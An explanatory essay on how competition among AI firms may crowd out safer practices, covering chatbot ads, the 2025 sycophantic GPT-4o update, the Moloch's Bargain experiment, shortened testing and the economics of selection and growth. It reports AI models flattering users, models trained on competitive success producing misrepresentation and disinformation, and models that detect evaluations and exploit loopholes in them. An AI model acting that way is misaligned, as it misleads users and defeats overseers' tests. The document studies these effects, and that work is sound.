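# When Competition Drives Out Safer AI Products

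## How a safer product can lose a market

Firms that sell similar products often differ in how much risk they accept for their customers or for everyone else. Sometimes the riskier way of building, releasing or funding a product earns more, which puts the more careful firm under pressure. That firm may shrink, copy its rival, or still do well. Economists have studied this problem in cases as different as child labour and corporate accounting. AI chatbots became a new case in 2026, when one leading company began selling advertising inside its product and a close rival refused to do so.

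Suppose two firms sell chatbots that most users could not tell apart. Each takes in ten billion dollars a year (the figures here are invented) from subscriptions and business contracts, and spends nearly all of it on staff, computing power and the free version that brings in new users. In January one firm starts showing ads under the answers free users get. By December the ads have earned it a billion dollars. It spends part of that on letting free users send more messages a day, and part on training its next model. The other firm still pays for its free users from subscription revenue, so it keeps their daily limit tight. So far the damage is slight, with some students and casual users opening the first firm's app when they hit the limit on the second's.

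In the second year, the ad-supported firm's larger audience lets it sell more ads, and its ad revenue doubles. The extra money helps it release a slightly better next model, or release it a little sooner, and now the ad-free firm also loses some of the paying customers whose money it had counted on. The ad-free firm can shrink its free version further, raise prices, look for customers who never cared about the free version, or start selling ads.

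The ad-free firm could instead end the same two years ahead if enough customers prefer a chatbot without ads. Ads irritate people, and a business that wants unsponsored advice may pay extra to avoid them.

The real pair are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some American users of its free version and of Go, its cheapest subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI said that ads pay for the computing behind the free and cheap versions and help it keep improving what it offers, which fits the first year of the example. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. In early December the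 company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion. That figure projects a holiday shopping spike over twelve months, and EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives the rate before the holidays as $2 billion.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. The company earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions and reinvests it in the product. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* calls this policy "a choice with tradeoffs". Anthropic also reserved the right to change the policy, provided it explains why. This real case is only ten months old, so how its second year will go is not yet known.

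### What counts as a less safe practice

A *less safe practice* is a way of building, releasing or funding a product that benefits the firm but raises the risk of harm to users or others. The firm's *edge* is the extra revenue, users or capability it gets compared with a rival that forgoes the practice. The definition excludes recklessness that brings the firm no gain, which competition tends to discourage even without outside intervention.

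It is debatable whether advertising belongs under this heading. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic worries that when a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with advertisers has a reason to look for a sale as well as the most likely cause. It also objects to ads that are kept separate from the answers, because they reward an AI company for the time people spend in its app. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an ad-free product, but the incentive it describes is real.

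That incentive leads companies to train for engagement, which means adjusting a model so that people stay longer and return more often. Companies can do this even if they don't run ads. The most useful conversation may be short, though, and a model may keep people talking by agreeing with them, including vulnerable people whose beliefs are harming them.

Early release is the practice with the clearest commercial cost to a company that forgoes it. Anthropic had a first version of Claude shortly before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but held it back for roughly six months because its staff were unsure how safe it was. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic gave up a possible *first-mover advantage*, the larger market share that a firm keeps because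 it released its product before its rival.

A firm can also save time by testing less before release, which has become more tempting as good tests have become harder to run. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests may miss dangerous capabilities. Skipping the difficult tests saves money, and customers see no difference on the day of release.

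The last main kind is looser limits on use. A chatbot that refuses to help with dangerous biology will sometimes refuse an honest student. Amodei's example is someone who claims to be doing virology coursework at Stanford and asks how to make a particular plasmid, a small ring of DNA. A firm with looser limits annoys fewer such customers and spends less on filters. Amodei thought that Anthropic could block this narrow range of requests without hurting its business. If so, a firm gains little by not blocking them.

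### The safety that buyers do not pay for

Some kinds of safety are part of a product's quality, so companies will provide them without a law. If a coding assistant invents test results, for example, customers will complain and the company will hurry to fix it. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay critical of leaving safety to competition, acknowledges that customers complain about unreliable models and that once one company finds a fix, the others have to match it.

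When a model helps a customer make a pathogen, the customer gets what he wanted and the company gets its fee, but the people who fall ill had no part in the sale. This is *external harm*, which falls on people other than the seller and the buyer, so neither has a market reason to prevent it. Advertising is an intermediate case. Any harm it does falls on the user, who could in principle leave, but a user who gets slightly worse advice about sleep has no way of knowing it.

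Allan Dafoe, who founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, points out that safety is hard to separate from performance because much of what makes a system safe also makes it work. If safety helps a firm win, competing firms will provide it. He therefore suggests treating the safety at stake in a race as a residual, meaning whatever protects people without also improving performance.

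Mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out what happens inside a model, shows how the residual can shrink. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had paid a team to do this work for about four years without seeing any commercial value, and was only just starting to see a little. During those four years, the work belonged to the residual. As it becomes useful for building better products, it leaves the residual, and rivals have a selfish reason to do it too.

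If safety means only what does not help a firm to win, as Dafoe defines it, then it is close to true by definition that competition neglects it. We still need to find out how much of safety fits that definition, and the answer will differ from one practice to the next. Dafoe also expects neglect to be worst when firms are running level. A firm far ahead or far behind gains little from one more dollar spent on winning, while two level firms gain a lot. Some firms will then drop out, and those that stay will spend more on winning and less on everything else.

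### Selection and adaptation

A market can become less safe because safer firms drop out or because firms spend less on safety. *Selection* occurs when firms with one practice grow and firms with another shrink or close, without any firm changing its practice. *Adaptation* occurs when firms change their own practices to keep up with rivals. Either can end in *crowding out*, when a safer firm closes, sells itself, retreats to a niche or gives up the safer practice.

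The selection argument goes back to the economist Armen Alchian, who came to it through military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009). In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) challenged the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. He wrote that nobody can do this when the future is uncertain, and that economists do not need to assume it, because the market keeps the firms that happen to make a profit and removes those that make losses, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on that road are soon the only ones still moving, and they look wise although they were just lucky. If the petrol were moved to another road, the pattern of travel would change even though no traveller had changed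 course.

Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose pay rises and every businessman truthfully says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm still comes to use less labour. In the pessimistic story about AI, safety testing takes the place of labour, and the industry becomes less careful even if every company keeps its principles.

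Alchian's test for survival is positive profit, not the highest profit, which weakens the argument that competition drives out careful firms. A firm that forgoes ad revenue and earns less than its rival survives as long as it covers its costs. It is in danger only if the rival's extra spending raises what every firm must pay to stay in business.

Selection and adaptation leave different evidence. Under selection, safe firms close and the survivors keep their existing policies, so the evidence is a list of closures, which would include Neeva, an ad-free search engine that closed in 2023. Under adaptation, the same firms stay in business but change their policies, for example by rewording a promise or cutting a testing period from months to weeks. Adaptation is easier to miss because the careful firms all survive and probably still describe themselves as careful.

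Closures are also hard to interpret, because luck affects which firms survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the first winner loses the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing through luck alone. Long survival therefore proves little unless one knows how many started. Very few started in AI. Amodei counted three to five companies that could build the most advanced models before the Chinese developer DeepSeek joined them. With so few companies, luck could explain either the failure or the success of one careful firm.

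Alchian also allowed for adaptation. Firms that cannot work out the best policy imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, which may not be what made those firms successful. If a company with ads pulls ahead because it has better engineers, its rivals may still conclude that they need ads.

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains why a firm might copy a practice that its owner dislikes. He assumes that owners care about ethics and treat it as a normal good, something that people buy more of as they grow richer. Suppose one manufacturer hires children because they cost less than adults, and cuts his prices. His competitors' profits fall, so they are willing to pay less to avoid child labor, until they hire children too or go out of business. This can happen even if all the owners are equally decent and none is especially greedy.

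In four of Shleifer's five examples, the objectionable conduct cuts costs. In the fifth, universities take up commercial sports and research to pay for professors and laboratories. This case is closer to a chatbot with ads, because the conduct raises revenue that pays for quality. Universities that refuse may fall too far behind to catch up. Shleifer has little faith in the usual remedies. Customers want cheap shoes now, even if they may later object to child labour, and regulators who fight a cost-cutting practice often lose. Moral pressure works best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, which can charge extra for its brand. He is still optimistic because he thinks competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay for better conduct. That may be right about child labour over a century, but it is not much help with a technology that changes every few months.

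Other economists dispute how general the mechanism is. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, find that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their conduct by its consequences. They make an exception for highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, whose standards competition may lower, and a company founded to promote safety closely resembles these. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, shows that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specialising. This is somewhat reassuring for a chatbot maker that can survive by serving one kind of customer, but the market for the most advanced models has never had many small firms.

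### Two predictions about AI

In June 2024, the technology investor David Sacks stated the pessimistic prediction bluntly. He said that with many companies competing to advance AI, those that care more about safety than the others will lose, and he called the effect Darwinian. Sacks was not a campaigner for regulation. He later served as the White House's special adviser on AI, and headlines on Fortune's *David Sacks* page show that by August 2026 he was complaining that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers.

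Anthropic holds the opposite view and has built its strategy on it. *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists among the company's values starting a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete to build the safest systems, and adds that "the market agrees". The main example is the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. It was a *voluntary commitment*, a safety promise that a company is not legally required to make and can usually change on its own. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

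Sacks's and Anthropic's predictions could both come true at once, for different practices. Sacks describes selection, in which careful firms fall behind and others take over. Anthropic describes upward adaptation, in which a careful firm does well enough that others imitate it. There is some evidence for Anthropic's prediction, but it is weak, because a rival that publishes a framework has not yet given up any revenue. Firms can also imitate a competitor that lowers its standards. When Anthropic loosened its own policy in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praised the company's candour but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

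Financial incentives currently favour speed. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, which the leading developers can earn back only by outpacing one another. She also reports the counterargument that the threat of lawsuits or prosecution gives companies a reason to make their products safe. Such liability could make sellers pay for some of the harm their products do to others.

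### Four conditions

Which prediction is more accurate for a given practice depends first on the size of the advantage. Three billion dollars a year from ads would transform a company that earns ten billion but make little difference to one that earns two hundred billion. A careful firm is in danger if it falls below the *minimum viable scale*, the smallest revenue or user base at which a firm can pay for a competitive product. Above that scale, it can be poorer than its rival and still stay in business.

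Whether the edge compounds matters just as much. In the opening example, the firm's 10% revenue lead grew because the firm spent the money on things that brought in more users. If the money had gone to shareholders, the lead would have stayed at 10%. A lead that helps to produce a larger lead is a *compounding advantage*. *Increasing returns* are a stronger condition, in which a firm's growth rate rises with its size, so even a small edge can decide a market.

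If buyers notice the harm and care about it, the less safe firm loses customers, and its advantage shrinks or becomes a disadvantage. This works for unreliable code and perhaps for advertising, but hardly at all for harm to people other than the buyer, since the buyer may notice it and still have no reason to leave.

The last condition is whether rivals can copy each other. A careful firm that could start selling ads within months will probably do so before it goes bankrupt. Once both firms sell ads, neither has an advantage, and the users of both bear the risk. Safety measures also spread by copying, more easily when they are cheap. Anthropic says that it could afford its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own, but that the stricter ones in its earlier plans might prove impossible without collective action.

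## What a less safe practice earns

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising is the less safe practice whose revenue is easiest to measure, because a company can count what it earns from ads separately from its other revenue. In its American ad test, which began in February 2026, OpenAI showed no ads to users it believed were under 18 or in conversations about health, mental health or politics. It matched each ad to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers received total views and clicks but could not see the chats.

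The business then grew quickly. In May OpenAI opened a self-service tool for small advertisers, and by mid-August it was selling ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By 24 September it listed 63 countries, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). Ad revenue rose from an annual rate of $100 million in March to $1 billion by the end of August, according to Emarketer's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*.

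Because the business is growing this fast, these annual rates overstate its actual revenue for the year. OpenAI's target was $2.5 billion of actual ad revenue in 2026. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* that the August figure made the target nearly impossible to meet. If the annual rate changed steadily between the reported figures and stayed at the Cyber Monday level of $3 billion for all of December, revenue for the year would be a little under $1 billion.

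OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in October (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*), so ads, at their pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year, brought in only about 4% of it. The invented firm in the opening example earned 10% from ads in its first year, so the real edge is less than half as large. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so ads bring in roughly $2 per user per year, although many of those users pay for a version without ads or live where OpenAI does not sell them.

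The 4% needs adjusting before it is compared with Anthropic's revenue, because the two companies count some partner sales differently. When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's revenue would have been about $70 billion under Anthropic's method, and about 3% of it would have come from ads.

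Ads have not visibly lifted OpenAI's total revenue either. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, puts annualized revenue at the end of November at about the same level as two months earlier. Ad revenue grew that autumn, but an extra billion dollars might not show up in the rounded totals.

Even 4% is a gross figure. The net figure would subtract the cost of running an ad business and the revenue lost when customers leave because of ads. It would add the subscriptions of people who upgrade to avoid ads and the value of the users whom a more generous free version attracts. OpenAI has published none of these. It said in March that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them, but did not publish the measures. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* found that most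 members of its consumer panel would put up with ads in return for free access, though they disliked ads that blur into the answers. Panel responses are weak evidence of what people will do, but both sources suggest that few users will leave over clearly labelled ads.

Among the leading developers, Anthropic has refused ads most clearly. Google was less categorical. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app, but Google already sold ads beside AI answers in its search engine. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and developers, so by refusing ads it probably gives up much less revenue than OpenAI earns from them.

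Anthropic has other reasons besides the conflict of interest described earlier. People tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and the company found that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude were sensitive or deeply personal. It also says that developers do not yet understand well how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so training one under advertising incentives might change it in ways nobody intended. Anthropic expects those incentives to expand once they are part of a company's revenue targets.

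OpenAI's original rules address part of this, since Anthropic's example of a user who sleeps badly concerns health, and OpenAI did not allow ads on that topic during its test. Anthropic's case is stronger on expansion. By August, OpenAI was offering advertisers custom audiences and bidding tied to results, and it planned to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users. This doesn't prove that ads have changed any answers. The harm from ads in chatbots is still a prediction, although the ads are already bringing in revenue.

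### Flattery and engagement

A company can also gain users by making its model more agreeable. The best-documented case of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

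Developers train such a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it to give answers that score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that this was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday,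 which took about a day.

OpenAI did not say how large the gain in the A/B test was. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, New York Times, 2025) reported that users were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI released. It also reported that in October 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, its head of product told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The 5% is a target, not a measurement, but it gives an idea of the stakes.

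Experiments outside the companies had similar results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

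Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found much the same in politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and short conversations with the agreeable ones left them with more extreme views and more certainty. Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, and buyers who don't recognize sycophancy as a defect can't penalize products for it.

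Flattery does not always work. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found that a chatbot with an already friendly manner seemed less authentic, and lost trust, when it also shifted its views to match the user's. A company whose product flatters too much may therefore lose its advantage, as OpenAI did within a weekend. These experiments also lasted only minutes, and users' willingness to return after one chat is a poor predictor of whether they will still subscribe a year later. There is good evidence that mild flattery helps a product win the first comparison, but much less on whether flattery keeps customers.

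### Training a model to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when developers train a model directly on competitive success. They trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

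For every item, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and picked one. In the simpler training method, El and Zou kept the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and trained the model to produce more like it. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The trained model then competed against the untrained version, so a result of 50% would mean that training gave no advantage. GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

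The results for text feedback were as follows.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm checked | Messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
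| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the posts. All this happened despite instructions to stay truthful. Some of the falsehoods were trivial. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

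The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. When Llama's win rate rose by 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14% rise came with a gain of 5.9 points and amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in every 300. The abstract's election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation. The social media figures do belong together, and they are the most worrying because Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled.

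Two results fit the paper's thesis badly. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, which suggests that some of the deception is a side effect of further training and has little to do with competition. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the two causes.

Simulated audiences are cheap enough to judge thousands of messages, and in this case they predicted real preferences well. El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, one from the trained Llama and one from the untrained Llama. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated audience. That check covered only sales and one model, and the participants did not spend any money.

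Simulated customers also never receive the product, so they cannot discover that the case is not silicone, return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. In a real market, those reactions would make deception expensive. The experiment therefore measures the advantage of deception before any punishment. This is a fair model of a campaign statement in the last week before an election, but a poor model of a shop that depends on repeat customers.

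### Early release and shorter testing

OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that the company was giving staff and outside groups days for evaluations that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, so some of the reduction in testing time probably did not make its models less safe.

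The time saved is fairly clear, but its value is not. Suppose a new model would raise the revenue of a company the size of OpenAI by 10% (an invented figure). Each month of earlier release would then be worth about $400 million, far more than a month of testing could plausibly cost, so the company would be strongly tempted to cut testing short.

The arithmetic assumes that a new model brings in new money straight away, but it may not. OpenAI released new versions of its flagship models on 17 November 2026, and its annualized revenue was about the same at the end of the month as in September. Two weeks is a short time, and Ammon News adds that a billing mistake had given most users a discount on the new models. Still, a company that skipped a month of testing for that launch would have gained little extra revenue by December.

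Haste can also be expensive. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after an advert for its new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error.

### Safety work that improves the product

Researchers call the performance a model loses through safety work the *alignment tax*. A developer that skips the work gains a performance advantage of the same size.

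In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful, truthful and harmless. The trained model did worse on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing in some of the original training text reversed most of that decline. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training of the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, so a rival that skipped this step would have saved almost no computing power and sold a much worse product.

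The effect seems to depend on the model's size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that similar training at Anthropic hurt small models badly but improved larger ones on tests where they had to answer without examples.

Safety work can make a product worse. Training on people's ratings improves the product because it gives people what they like, but that can also produce sycophancy. The loss in quality is easier to see when the safety work protects someone other than the customer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning.

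Filters are another such case. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, so a rival without them would have had a cost advantage. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a version that needed a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline filter and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Leaving out the filters would then have given a rival almost no advantage, because a company had paid researchers to make them cheaper to run and less likely to refuse ordinary requests.

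| Practice | Measured gain | Measured harm | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads in a chatbot | About 4% of OpenAI's revenue before the 2026 holidays | None measured so far | Company statements and press reports; gross revenue only |
| A more flattering model | Users prefer it and are more willing to return; size of the commercial gain unpublished | Users more certain of being right and less willing to repair conflicts | Good experiments, but short; one real release, described by the company and the press |
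| Training on competitive success | 0.5 to 7.5 points in win rate with text feedback | Most kinds of deception rose; one fell | Simulated audiences and small models; one check with people |
| Shorter testing | Months cut to days; commercial value unknown | Dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed; no measured rate | Press interviews |
| No training on human ratings | Under 2% of computing power saved, and a worse product | Less truthful and less helpful answers | Strong, but from 2022 models |
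| No filters against weapons misuse | 23.7% of running costs in 2025, far less by 2026 | Easier misuse, which falls on outsiders | Detailed tests by the company that built the filters |

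## How a small edge becomes a large one

Chatbot ads and training on competitive success have given firms small edges so far. A careful firm could survive for years alongside a rival with such an edge if the edge did not compound.

### A model of two firms

A simple model shows how much depends on that condition. It is only an illustration with invented numbers. Each firm grows according to the equation

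dR/dt = g · R^φ

R is the firm's resources, meaning the revenue and computing power it can put back into its product, measured in multiples of its starting size. Time, t, is in years, so dR/dt is how fast resources are growing at a given moment. The number g is how much growth a firm gets from a given amount of resources, and it is higher for the less safe firm. The exponent φ (phi) determines how growth depends on size, and it is the same for both firms.

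If φ is 0, a firm adds the same amount every year, whatever its size. If φ is 1, a firm twice as large adds twice as much, so its percentage growth stays constant, as with compound interest. Between 0 and 1, larger firms add more dollars but grow more slowly in percentage terms. Above 1, there are increasing returns, so larger firms grow faster even in percentage terms. In AI, φ depends on loops such as the one in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), where better models raise a firm's revenue, which pays for more computing power.

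In this example, two firms start at the same size, but the less safe firm's g is 10% higher. The safer firm has a g of 0.69, so the firm doubles in size in a year if φ is 1.

When φ is below 1, R^(1−φ) rises linearly over time, at a rate proportional to g. After long enough, the starting size hardly matters, so this quantity is 1.1 times as large for the less safe firm as for the careful one. The ratio of their sizes therefore settles at 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1−φ). This ratio is 1.21 when φ = 0.5 (a power of 2) and about 2.6 when φ = 0.9 (a power of 10).

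| φ | Less safe firm's size, relative to the careful firm | Its share of the two firms' total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 1.10 | 52% |
| 0.5 | Settles at 1.21 | 55% |
| 0.9 | Settles near 2.6 | 72% |
| 1 | 2 after 10 years, 9 after 32 years, still rising | 67%, then 90%, tending to 100% |
| 1.5 | 9 after 2.5 years, without limit soon afterwards | 90%, then 100% |

A careful firm with 45% of a market is in no trouble, and one with 28% may still have a good business. The gap also widens slowly. With φ = 0.9, the less safe firm has only 60% of the market after ten years.

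With φ = 1, the less safe firm eventually takes the whole market, but this can take decades. If the careful firm doubles every year and its rival's growth rate is 10% higher, the rival needs about 32 years to reach a 90% share. By then the careful firm would be about 3.5 billion times its original size, and no market has room for that. If the careful firm could grow only a hundredfold before the market filled up, its rival would finish with a share of about 61%. With an edge of 4% instead of 10%, reaching a 90% share would take about 80 years.

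### Increasing returns and the head start

The outcome is very different when φ is above 1. With φ = 1.5, the less safe firm has a 53% share after one year and 62% after two, as one might expect from a modest edge. Six months later it has 90%. At about 2.6 years its size in the equation becomes infinite, so the careful firm's share is zero even though it has grown to 121 times its original size.

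*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that it is much harder for growth to become infinite in a finite time when each round of feedback takes time. A company has to collect revenue, buy chips and train a model before the next round can begin. Growth is then far more likely to keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite. The gap between the two firms would still widen at an increasing rate, but over a longer period.

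Increasing returns can also protect a careful firm if it starts far enough ahead. With φ = 1.5, a careful firm that starts more than 21% larger than its rival wins the whole market despite the rival's 10% edge, because its size helps it more than the less safe practice helps the rival. The required ratio of starting sizes is 1.1 raised to the power 1/(φ−1), so the careful firm needs a head start of only 10% when φ is 2 but about 160% when φ is 1.1, and no head start is large enough when φ is 1.

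At φ = 1.5, a firm grows 21% in its first three months or so, so waiting three months to release a product sets a firm back as much as giving up a permanent 10% edge. A careful firm that reached the market a few months before its rival could make up for lacking that edge, but a careful firm that held its product back for those months would lose both the head start and the edge. This makes early release more tempting than advertising in this kind of market.

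### Survival of everybody

Biologists use the same equation for molecules that copy themselves. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013) describes how Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith distinguished three cases. An exponent below 1 gives "survival of everybody", an exponent of 1 gives survival of the fittest, and an exponent above 1 gives "survival of the common", in which the type that is already numerous wins. Most artificial self-copying molecules that chemists have studied have an exponent of one half, because the copies interfere with further copying. A firm is in a similar position if each new customer is harder to find than the last.

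David Sacks called the defeat of careful AI firms Darwinian. In this model, the Darwinian result occurs only when φ equals 1. If φ is below 1, the careful firm keeps a fixed share, and if φ is above 1, the winner may simply be whichever firm was larger.

Evolutionary economists track market shares with a related tool, *replicator dynamics*, in which a firm's share rises when it grows faster than the average firm and falls when it grows more slowly. For two firms, the yearly change in the less safe firm's share is the product of the two firms' shares and the difference between their growth rates. With φ = 1 and equal shares, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.069, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. When the less safe firm has a 90% share, its gain falls to 0.6 points a year because few customers are left to win.

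*Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) applied this approach to a population of competing firms. Under Fisher's principle, which comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher, the speed at which a population's average changes depends on how much its members differ. If every AI company tested its models for the same number of weeks, selection could not shorten the average testing time, and it would fall only if companies changed their own practice.

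### Luck

In the equation, the same starting point always gives the same winner. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how chance can determine the winner instead. In this model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer the first and half the second, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If the first gets far enough ahead, even customers who naturally prefer the second choose the first. Every later customer does the same, and the market is locked in.

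Arthur found that the worse technology can win, and that knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict the winner. Ordinary taxes and subsidies do little to dislodge a technology that has already won. If each technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it, for instance because adoption raises the price of its inputs, customers turn to whichever is behind and the two share the market.

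*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* includes a formula for markets where more customers naturally prefer one option than the other. Suppose that eleven customers prefer the less safe firm for every ten who prefer the careful one, and that a lead of ten customers locks in the market. The formula then gives the less safe firm a 72% chance of taking the whole market and the careful firm a 28% chance. If the careful firm starts five customers ahead, its chance rises to 55%.

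The result also depends on how quickly the market locks in. The less safe firm wins only 57% of the time if a lead of three customers is enough to lock in the market, but 99% of the time if it takes a lead of fifty. Strong increasing returns therefore make luck matter more relative to the edge. When a market locks in early, the winner's success is poor evidence that its practice was more profitable.

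Arthur's own examples include the petrol car. According to the working paper behind the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than existing steam cars. Larger manufacturers switched to petrol and steam never caught up, although Arthur thinks steam might have been the better technology if it had been developed equally. The working paper also describes a way out of lock-in, in which both technologies can survive because the benefits of adoption run out at some point.

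### When leaders pull further ahead

So far we have taken φ as given. Real firms decide how much to invest and what to charge, and those decisions can widen or close a lead.

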